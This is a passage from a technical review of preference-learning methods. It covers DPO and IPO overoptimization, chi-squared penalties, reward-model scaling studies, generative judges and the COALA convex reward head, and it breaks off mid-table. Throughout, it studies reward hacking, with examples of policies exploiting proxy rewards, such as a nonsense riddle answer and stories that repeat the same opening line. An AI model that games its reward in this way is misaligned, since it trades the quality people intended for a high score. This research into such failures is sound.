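As β decreased and the trained policies moved further from the reference, the win rate first rose and then fell. Rafailov and colleagues fitted this pattern with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had developed for separate reward models:

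R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

Here R is the win rate, and a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

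Most runs with a weak penalty reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, the KL divergence kept rising while the win rate fell. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate, so a developer could not have used either to find the best checkpoint.

Models trained with IPO overoptimized less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes IPO as resolving DPO's overoptimization because its preferences are bounded. The 2024 experiments support the weaker conclusion that IPO reduces overoptimization, since the smaller models deteriorated under all three losses.

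Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that appear in no comparison. Possible responses far outnumber comparisons, so many policies minimize the loss. Some of these policies give almost all their probability to a response outside the data, such as C in the IPO example.

A table trained from the reference policy would keep C's score unchanged, because the comparisons involve only A and B. A network shares weights between responses, so training on A and B also changes C's score. To see where the probability goes, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a task in which they could list every possible sequence of actions. With only one training comparison, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. The results varied considerably between runs of DPO, as expected if the loss does not determine a unique policy.

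The smallest language model did worst, moving furthest from the reference at a given β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Response length also explained more of the implicit reward in this model than in the larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, which generalize poorly to unfamiliar responses. Penalizing length changed how win rate varied with KL divergence but did not stop the decline in win rate.

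These models are now old and small. In the best recent replication, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B. With DPO, every model's win rate against its own starting point rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was again worse than the best one available. The decline came later than in 2024, but the models and data also differed. The replication extends the finding to larger models, but not to the strongest current ones, since all four base models date from 2023 or 2024.

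### Changing the penalty instead of the model

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it depends on the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Making a response 22,000 times as likely adds only 10 to that logarithm. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is, up to constants, the ratio itself averaged over the policy's own responses.

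That average also measures how far reward errors can grow. Suppose the fitted reward has a mean squared error of ε² on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average absolute error on the new policy's responses is at most

ε √(E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]).

A policy that favours responses the reference policy rarely produces therefore receives a larger penalty where the reward is less reliable. The penalty is thus a form of pessimism that requires no feature map or covariance matrix.

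The resulting algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization, is almost the same as DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips very large gaps. If rewards lie between 0 and R, this lowers the limit on π/π_ref for the optimal policy from e^(R/β) to the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, the learned policy's loss relative to any policy π* is at most of the order of

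√(C log(N/δ)/n), where C = E_π*[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Here N is the number of policies in the class, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. As in the pessimistic linear bound, the data need to cover only π*, but here the policies may come from a neural network. The constant grows exponentially with R, and the best β depends on C, which is unknown in practice. The class must also contain the optimal policy under the new penalty.

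One of their examples has four responses. The reference policy produces a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The reward class contains two functions. Both give a₀ a reward of 1/2 and a₃ a reward of 0, but one gives a₁ a reward of 1 and a₂ a reward of 0, while the other swaps those two rewards. The data often contain neither a₁ nor a₂, so both functions fit the data equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one.

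Suppose that happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. The DPO policy then chooses the worthless response a₂ about 96% of the time, while the chi-squared policy chooses it about 0.5% of the time and a₀ more than 99% of the time. A larger β helps DPO, but only up to a point, because it also moves the policy back toward a₃. Even at its best β, about 0.15, DPO loses 0.03 compared with always choosing a₀, roughly ten times as much as the chi-squared policy loses at β = 0.05.

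Another common remedy adds a supervised loss to DPO so that the policy keeps imitating good responses. Huang and colleagues note that existing guarantees for this method require the policy class to satisfy a convexity condition that language models do not meet, and prove that the method can fail without it.

The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues point out that this is often false, because developers train small models on comparisons of responses from larger ones. They propose an alternative, PEPO, which trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data. It then favours responses on which the policies agree, by scoring each response according to the lowest probability that any of them gives it, after a correction for scale. They compared the methods on data that included responses from GPT-4:

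| Base model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model, each at the method's best epoch, so they compare peak quality rather than stability. PEPO's win rates also levelled off instead of falling, as long as it combined enough policies. Combining too many made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each policy learned from less data. PEPO's theorem applies to tables of prompts and responses, so it too relies on pessimism rather than a restricted class.

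### Which failures a smaller class would have prevented

A smaller reward class can prevent infinite gaps by pooling judgements. Suppose people judge 1,000 different pairs once each, and the response with one more source wins 700 times. A tabular reward, which scores each response separately, fits an infinite gap to every pair. A linear reward whose only feature is the number of sources has a single weight to fit to all 1,000 results, and the best fit is about 0.85 per source. Adding features makes infinite gaps more likely, but a ridge penalty or IPO's finite target prevents them in a class of any size.

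Pooling would help with a rarely compared response such as C if C shares its features with responses that people compare often, because those comparisons then help to determine C's reward. But if C differs from those responses in a direction that no other comparison covers, C's single result still determines a weight. This is why greedy linear fitting fails in the four-response counterexample, even though the weights are bounded.

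A smaller class can make matters worse for responses that nobody compared. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the class contains only two reward functions, one of them correct, and this restriction forces the learner to give either a₁ or a₂ the highest reward. Nothing in the data would have led a table trained from the reference policy to raise either. Huang and colleagues likewise observe that a restricted class can extrapolate aggressively and incorrectly to responses outside the data.

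The language-model experiments support the same conclusion, since the smallest model overoptimized soonest and relied most on length. They are weaker evidence about linear rewards, because a small network still has a non-convex loss and learns its own features. A linear reward without a length feature could still reward length indirectly, through any feature correlated with it.

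## Whether larger reward models are exploited more or less

The smallest language model deteriorated soonest under DPO, but that doesn't show whether a simpler reward model is safer. A DPO policy is also its own reward model, so both change size together. A direct test has to vary the reward model while keeping the policy the same.

Larger reward models could plausibly be exploited either more or less than smaller ones. A reward model with few weights may have fewer irregularities for a policy to exploit. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose that reward hacking results from compression. A reward model reduces many human concerns to one score, so it can give the same score to responses of very different quality. They list limited model capacity among the causes, so if they are right, smaller reward models should be easier to exploit.

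### Reward models of different sizes, tested against a known reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the test affordable by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could track true quality, as the gold model defines it, throughout optimization.

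They optimized the policy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. With d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another, which Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO, for reinforcement learning:

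best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization reverses the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β), and falls back to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

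Larger proxies led to better gold scores. For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so size affected only the term that causes the decline. Lowering β moves the peak of the reinforcement learning curve to a larger KL divergence and, as long as α is greater than β, makes it higher. For example, with invented values and α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 41 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.2. Policies therefore began to exploit smaller reward models sooner, meaning that quality peaked closer to the original policy.

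The largest proxy was not the easiest to exploit, even though it had about 33,000 weights per training comparison and the smallest had about 33. It should have been the easiest if estimation error from extra weights were the main cause of reward hacking.

Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons repeatedly made little difference. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 comparisons and 0.693 for guessing.

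### Why noise alone cannot cause the decline

Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Responses with proxy score s then have an average gold score of

s · Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, the average gold score is 75% of the proxy score. Noise of this kind makes the gain in gold score smaller than the gain in proxy score, but never negative. Gao and colleagues link such errors to α.

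A decline requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data, as in the earlier example of a reward based on the number of paragraphs. Gao and colleagues think such errors are mostly responsible for β, and they interpret β's decrease in larger reward models as a gain in robustness.

In one published example, best-of-n used the 12-million-parameter proxy to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 1,000 it selected a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000 it selected a sentence about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's.

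One weakness of the method is that the gold model also makes mistakes, and the proxies share its GPT-3 architecture. A larger proxy may therefore do better partly because it resembles the gold model more closely, including in its mistakes. With human judges in place of the gold model, the benefit of size could be smaller.

### How far more comparisons can raise the peak

In a recent update, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that applies to every reward model, however expressive. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others. If a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed what is possible by picking the best of about 2pM random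 draws:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. With p = 1 and a large K, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%.

The independence assumption rules out pooling judgements across similar responses, and this pooling is the main advantage of a linear reward. The limit therefore need not hold for a linear reward whose features predict quality.

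Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning all the weights. With noiseless labels, the peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the square root. They varied proxy size to check that the formula still held, and a good fit at each size does not show which size reaches the highest peak.

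### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Many newer systems use generative reward models, which are language models that write a verdict instead of computing a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies such models as judges that compare two stories written for the same prompt. Some judges are trained by supervised learning to answer immediately with A or B, while others are trained by reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning first. Both types come in five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

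Raychev and colleagues trained the gold judge, which has 32 billion parameters, on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as preferred. It agreed with 79% of held-out labels. They trained the smaller judges on the gold judge's verdicts, then used each smaller judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly generates two new stories, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss updates the policy.

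On human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the immediate judges did at every size. But policies trained by the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The peaks differed by 126 Elo points on average, which on the usual scale corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained by the immediate judges.

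The same mismatch appeared within a single training run. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Accuracy on human-written stories does not measure how well a judge compares stories written by the policy.

Size still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average gold rating over each run's five best checkpoints rose as the immediate judge grew:

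| Judge size | Immediate judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |

An immediate judge with 4 billion parameters reached 1,467. Size helped the reasoning judges less consistently, and the 14-billion-parameter one did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. The results do not show whether policies exploit small judges sooner, because the best runs were all close to their peak when the main ratings ended, at about step 460.

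The comparison with untrained judges is also mixed. With the immediate format, a trained 4-billion-parameter judge took the policy to a peak rating of 961, compared with 476 for the same model without judge training. With the reasoning format, the trained judge took the policy to 803, but by step 460 the rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 reached with the untrained judge.

Policy size may also affect how soon exploitation begins. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the newer study, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320. Smaller policies were still near their peak when training ended. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Gao and colleagues measured progress by KL divergence and the newer study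 used training steps.

The advantage of immediate judges is less certain than the advantage of larger ones. The gold judge also answers immediately, so it may share biases with the smaller immediate judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different, larger model to compare the best stories from both groups, it chose the immediate-judge story in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. The two types of judge also differ in training method, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. High gold ratings do not rule out reward hacking either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained by an immediate judge began with the same line.

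### Freezing the backbone

These experiments all vary the size of the whole reward model. Developers can also keep a large pretrained model and train only a small part of it. This approach is closer to the linear reward that convex fitting requires.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compare both options on the same 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2B. One reward model has a frozen backbone and a trained nonlinear head. Another starts from the same backbone and trains everything. Their own method also trains everything, but it keeps the original head that predicts text and adds a second head for the reward. The loss is

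(1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss,

where α is now the weight on the text-generation loss. Both heads read the same hidden states (the model's internal representation of the text), so the second term discourages training from destroying features that the model learned in pretraining. Yang and colleagues worry about this because a new reward head starts with random weights, and its early gradients can distort those features. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred responses.

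The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on two unfamiliar datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Reward model | Comparisons | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Frozen backbone | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
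| Fine-tuning with text-generation loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuning with text-generation loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model on familiar pairs, while full fine-tuning gained more than three points. Class misspecification would produce this pattern. An optimizer that failed to fit the nonlinear head could too, but inadequate features are the simpler explanation.

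With 40,000 comparisons, the frozen model trailed full fine-tuning by 4.9 points on familiar pairs but by only 1.7 and 0.9 points on the two unfamiliar datasets, so some of what full fine-tuning learned evidently did not transfer. Even so, preserving the pretrained features while adapting them worked better than freezing them, especially when data were limited. Yang and colleagues also report that their method reduced overoptimization with both best-of-n and PPO, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter gold model.

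### Updating only the head during policy training

With a frozen backbone, updating the reward model as the policy changes also takes little compute. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called R2M. At each step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. After updating the policy, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and trains the reward model on that pair. It leaves the backbone frozen but trains the scoring head and an attention module through which the reward model receives the policy's hidden states.

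A simpler baseline updates only the head, and another retrains the whole reward model on recorded preferences before policy training begins. The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The policy is LLaMA3-8B for dialogue and the smaller Pythia-2.8B for summarization. The dialogue figures are adjusted for response length.

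| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarization win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating only the head helped slightly with dialogue but considerably hurt summarization. One possible reason is that the labels for this update come from the reward model's own scores. If the model already overrates a feature, such as an apology, the responses it labels as preferred will tend to contain it, and the update will increase the feature's weight. R2M uses the same kind of label but did much better, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the information in the policy's hidden states. When they replaced those states with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%.

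R2M is therefore not an example of a small reward class resisting exploitation. A linear head on 4,096 features has about 4,000 weights, and the attention module adds roughly 34 million if both models have hidden states of that size. Even the baseline that updates only the head lacks the convexity guarantee, because its loss includes an entropy term that spreads out the scores within each group. That term is bounded, and a bounded function cannot be convex over the whole weight space unless it is constant.

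### Separating good features from few weights

A small pretrained network has fewer weights than a large one, and its features are worse because it learned less about language during pretraining. When Gao and colleagues made the proxy smaller, they therefore reduced both the number of weights and the quality of the features. A linear head on a large model combines few trained weights with rich features. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the head would have about 700 times fewer trained weights than their smallest proxy, while using features from a model more than twice the size of their largest, so their curves cannot be used to predict how such a reward would behave.

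| Comparison | Quality of features | Trained weights | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: small or large proxy | Changes | Changes | Similarity to the gold model |
| Raychev and colleagues: small or large judge | Changes | Changes | Similarity to the gold judge |
| Yang and colleagues: frozen or full fine-tuning | Same at the start | Changes | Fine-tuning adapts the features |
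| Huang and colleagues: head only or R2M | Same backbone | Changes | R2M receives extra inputs |

The evidence contradicts the claim that shrinking a reward model generally makes it harder to exploit, though fitting fewer weights to good features could still help. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If that held generally, a linear head would be safer only where it predicted preferences better. But the results with generative judges suggest that robustness depends on more than predictive accuracy.

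An experiment could isolate the effect of expressivity by changing only the reward model's head and keeping the backbone, its features, the comparisons and the starting policy fixed. The heads could range from a linear one, through a convex network such as the one in COALA, to ordinary networks of increasing width. Researchers would train a policy against each head and measure the true reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. Another run, with the whole reward model fine-tuned, would show how much adapting the features adds. The true reward should come from people or from a model unrelated to the backbone, so that larger heads do not benefit merely from resembling the model that supplies it.

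The scaling studies do not make this comparison, because they train whole networks. The frozen model in Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but its head is nonlinear, and the model it is compared with differs in its features as well as its number of weights. The frozen model's low accuracy shows that freezing a 2-billion-parameter backbone can reduce accuracy, but a larger backbone might already contain the features that this one lacked.

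## COALA: a convex network on a frozen language model

Fitting a linear head on a frozen language model is a convex problem. Fitting a network with one hidden layer can be reformulated as a convex problem too, and the network can represent rewards that are nonlinear in the language model's features. Feng and Pilanci (2026) use this reformulation in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. Their method, COALA (Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning Algorithm), trains such a network on the frozen model's features.

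### Rewriting a small network as a convex problem

Let φ be the feature vector that the frozen model computes for a text. A two-layer network computes

r(φ) = Σ_j a_j max(0, u_j·φ),

where each term is one hidden neuron, with a weight vector u_j and an output weight a_j. The function max(0, t) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Training usually minimizes a loss plus weight decay, (λ/2) Σ (‖u_j‖² + a_j²). This objective is not convex, because a_j multiplies u_j, as in the earlier example θ = ab, and because each ReLU switches between two formulas as u_j changes.

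*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) removes both obstacles. For a fixed set of n examples, a neuron with weight vector u is on for example i if u·φ_i ≥ 0, and its activation pattern is the list of examples for which it is on. Only finitely many patterns are possible, even though there are infinitely many weight vectors. While the pattern stays the same, the neuron's output on each example is linear in u, equal to u·φ_i if the neuron is on and zero otherwise.

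Pilanci and Ergen therefore give each pattern k its own weight vectors, v_k for neurons with a positive output weight and w_k for neurons with a negative one. Each vector must produce the pattern to which it belongs:

v_k·φ_i ≥ 0 if pattern k is on for example i, and v_k·φ_i ≤ 0 if it is off,

and likewise for w_k. These inequalities confine each vector to a cone, which is a convex set.

The product disappears when |a| and u merge into a single vector v = |a|u. Of all the ways to split v into a and u, weight decay is lowest when ‖u‖ = |a|, and it then equals λ‖v‖. A slope of 4, for instance, costs 8.5λ as 4 × 1 but only 4λ as 2 × 2. The new problem is to minimize

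loss + λ Σ_k (‖v_k‖ + ‖w_k‖),

where the prediction for example i is the sum of (v_k − w_k)·φ_i over the patterns that are on for it. The penalty uses lengths, not squared lengths, so it tends to set whole vectors to zero and leave only a few patterns in use. Statisticians call this a group penalty.

In the simplest case, where the input is a single number, there are only two patterns, one on for positive inputs and one on for negative inputs. The program therefore fits one slope to each side of zero. This is enough to represent −|φ|, which has the kind of peak that a linear reward could not represent in the robot-feeding task.

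Like the linear problem, the rewritten problem is convex because the prediction is linear in the trained weights. In effect, the network is a linear reward on a much longer feature vector, which contains a copy of φ for each pattern that is on and zeros for each pattern that is off.

Pilanci and Ergen prove that the convex problem and the original one have the same minimum value for any convex loss, provided that the program includes every pattern and the network has enough neurons (n + 1 are always enough). Each nonzero v_k converts back into a neuron with weights v_k/√‖v_k‖ and output weight √‖v_k‖. The optimum may not be unique. This is harmless in their example, because merging two neurons that point in the same direction does not change the function. But the theorem does not rule out optima that agree on the training examples and differ on new text.

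### What sampling the patterns gives up

With n examples whose features have rank r, the number of patterns is at most

2 Σ_{k=0}^{r−1} C(n − 1, k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For a fixed r this grows only polynomially with n, but it grows exponentially with r. The largest COALA experiments use about 59,000 training comparisons and 4,096 features. For that many examples, the bound is a number with more than 6,000 digits.

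Feng and Pilanci therefore sample patterns. They draw random vectors, record which examples each one turns on, and include only those patterns in the program. The sampled program is still convex, but its minimum can be higher than the network's because it may lack the patterns the best network would use. Sampling thus restricts expressivity more than freezing the backbone already does.

Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci (2022), in *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, gave conditions under which training with only a sample of the activation patterns still reaches the optimal solution. The main one is that the sample contains every pattern in that solution. Feng, Frangella and Pilanci (2024), in *CRONOS*, call these conditions "difficult to verify". Checking them requires knowing the optimal solution.

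A more recent result bounds the loss without that knowledge. Kim and Pilanci (2024), in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, prove that, with high probability,

p* ≤ p_sampled ≤ C √(log 2n) p*,

where p* is the original minimum and C is a constant of at least 1. In one of their tests, with 300 examples and 10 features, the full program would have had about 30^10 variables, yet a sample of about 30 neurons came close to the best objective.

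Feng and Pilanci cite this theorem to support their claim that the difference is negligible, but it proves something weaker. With 59,045 examples, √(log 2n) is about 3.4, so the theorem allows the sampled minimum to be more than three times the true one. It also assumes squared-error loss and independent, normally distributed features, which a language model's features are not. With 4,096 features and a 5% failure probability, it requires a width of about 103,000 neurons, more than the number of examples. The bound could be very loose, and sampling may work well for COALA in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

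Kim and Pilanci also prove that ordinary gradient methods, started from random weights, end within the same factor of the optimum, under the further assumption that fewer than half of the initial activation patterns change during training. When that assumption holds, their theory gives the sampled convex program no better guarantee than standard training.

### Phase I: fitting the network with CRONOS

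COALA's first phase trains the convex network to classify responses as preferred or rejected, using squared error. The solver, CRONOS, comes from the 2024 paper of that name. It applies the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into easier ones by giving each its own copy of the variables. Each iteration does the following:

1. Fit one copy of the weights to the labels by least squares, while keeping it close to the other copy and to the constraints. This means solving a large linear system, which CRONOS does approximately.
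2. Shrink each weight vector in the other copy, and set the shortest ones to zero. This handles the group penalty.
3. Set any negative slack variable to zero, to enforce the cone constraints.
4. Update a running record of the disagreements, so that the copies agree more closely in the next iteration.

After k iterations, the average of the solutions so far has an objective value within O(1/k) of the sampled program's minimum and violates the constraints by at most O(1/k). This guarantee holds for any positive value of the method's main setting, whereas a poor learning rate can make gradient descent diverge. However, Feng and colleagues ran only five ADMM iterations in all their experiments, too few for an O(1/k) bound to guarantee much.

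The experimental evidence for CRONOS is mixed. In Feng and Pilanci's tests, it classified responses more accurately than AdamW, a standard optimizer, in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B features, for example, it scored 71.0% against 68.6% on one dataset and 57.7% against 51.2% on another. But they describe the AdamW baseline as "vanilla", so it may not have been tuned. The 2024 paper did tune AdamW's learning rate, and CRONOS scored 77.7% against 73.7% on raw GPT-2 features for film reviews. The gap shrank to 93.9% against 93.7% after the features had been adapted to the reviews, which left the optimizer little to improve.

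### Phase II: reducing the preference loss to logistic regression

In the second phase, Feng and Pilanci freeze the hidden layer and retrain only the output weights θ. Let h be the vector of hidden-layer outputs, max(0, u_j·φ). They start from a preference loss with no reference policy:

−log σ(β log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − γ).

The positive offset γ sets a target margin between the two responses. Here π is the head's estimate that a response is the preferred one, σ(tθ·h), where the label t is +1 or −1, and not the language model's probability of producing that response.

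The derivation then sets the loser's probability to one minus the winner's. Write s for tθ·h. Since 1 − σ(s) = σ(−s) and σ(s)/σ(−s) = e^s, the log-ratio is simply s, and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(γ − βtθ·h)).

This is logistic regression with an offset, so it is convex in θ.

The result depends on making the two probabilities sum to one. If each response instead had its own probability σ(θ·h), the loss could be non-convex. For example, with β = 1, γ = 0, and a single hidden output equal to 0 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, the loss would be log(1 + 2σ(θ)). This rises from 0 to log 3 as θ increases over the real line, and a bounded, non-constant function on the real line cannot be convex.

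The assumption also changes what the head learns. An ordinary linear reward uses the difference between two feature vectors, but this formula contains only one. Feng and Pilanci describe π as a pairwise preference probability, but their notation doesn't make clear how both responses enter the formula. The most sensible reading is that each preferred response is an example labelled +1 and each rejected response is an example labelled −1. Hidden outputs are never negative, so if every label were +1, raising all the weights would reduce the loss toward zero without the head learning anything. Feng and Pilanci's project page, *COALA* (2026), supports this reading because its code extracts separate features for chosen and rejected responses.

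On that reading, the constant c(x) for each prompt no longer cancels. For example, a reward could score two answers to an easy question 5 and 4, and two answers to a hard question −4 and −5. It ranks both pairs correctly, but as a classifier with its threshold at zero, it gets half the answers wrong, because it accepts the worse answer to the easy question and rejects the better answer to the hard one. The head must therefore learn to ignore how well a prompt is usually answered, which pairwise fitting would not require. Using θ·(h_winner − h_loser) as the gap would avoid the problem and keep the loss convex.

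The settings β and γ also work differently from their counterparts in DPO. The loss has no penalty on θ, so doubling β only halves the best weights, and β does not control the distance from a reference policy. The offset γ inflates scores. If a response is preferred 70% of the time, the best score with β = 1 is 0.85 when γ = 0 but about 1.43 when γ = 1, which would correspond to being preferred 81% of the time.

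For this phase, Feng and Pilanci state a convergence rate of O(1/k²), so ten times as many iterations reduce the bound a hundredfold. This rate holds for accelerated gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW. The standard proof also assumes a finite minimizer, which logistic regression lacks on separable data.

Reaching the global optimum in each phase need not produce the best two-layer network for preferences, because the first phase chooses the hidden layer to minimize squared error and the second can only find the best solution that layer allows. A single phase might suffice, since the theorem of Pilanci and Ergen covers any convex loss and the 2024 paper includes a version of CRONOS for smooth losses such as logistic loss.

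### How the head changes the text

DPO changes the language model's weights, so the trained model simply generates text. COALA's head only produces scores, and something else has to turn them into different responses. An appendix describes the procedure, which guides the frozen model as it writes:

1. The language model proposes likely next tokens, at most 50, that together cover 90% of its probability.
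2. The head scores the text so far with each candidate added.
3. The program rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and uses them to reweight the model's probabilities. It does this once every five tokens.
4. It samples a token from the new distribution and continues.

The description is not fully consistent. The same appendix first describes the program as selecting the highest-scoring continuation, a much stronger intervention than sampling from adjusted probabilities. It also lists a setting of five candidates alongside the pool of up to 50. It mentions a guidance scale, which determines how strongly the scores count, but gives neither its value nor the reweighting formula. It is therefore unclear how far COALA's output distribution moves from the frozen model's.

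The head can only promote tokens that are already likely under the language model, so it cannot produce text that the model would almost never generate on its own. The rescaling also discards the size of the scores, so multiplying all the output weights by ten would multiply the reward margins by ten without changing the generated text.

The head also scores unfinished sentences during generation, although it was trained on recorded responses. An early word can score well or badly for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the finished answer.

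Guidance also adds computation during generation. Scoring 50 candidates every five tokens requires up to ten extra language-model evaluations per generated token, or one with five candidates. DPO adds none after training.

### Results against DPO and ORPO

Feng and Pilanci tested six models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer cover general helpfulness, and IMDb covers the sentiment of film reviews. The fourth, EduFeedback, is their own set of 65,606 comparisons from synthetic conversations between a student and a tutor. They compared COALA with DPO and with ORPO, which combines supervised training with a preference loss and also needs no reference model. They ran each setting three times.

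The main results come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. The last column shows the supervised model without preference training.

| Model and training data | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EduFeedback | 40.90 | 40.68 | 23.87 | 10.92 |
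| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDb | 27.64 | 21.79 | 12.10 | 8.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20.64 | 18.89 | 12.91 | 7.41 |
| Dolphin-7B, EduFeedback | 40.81 | 34.73 | 25.06 | 17.36 |
| Dolphin-7B, IMDb | 39.72 | 33.86 | 24.90 | 16.21 |
| Dolphin-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.58 | 26.41 | 22.94 | 14.88 |
| Mistral-7B, EduFeedback | 24.61 | 24.19 | 17.01 | 6.80 |
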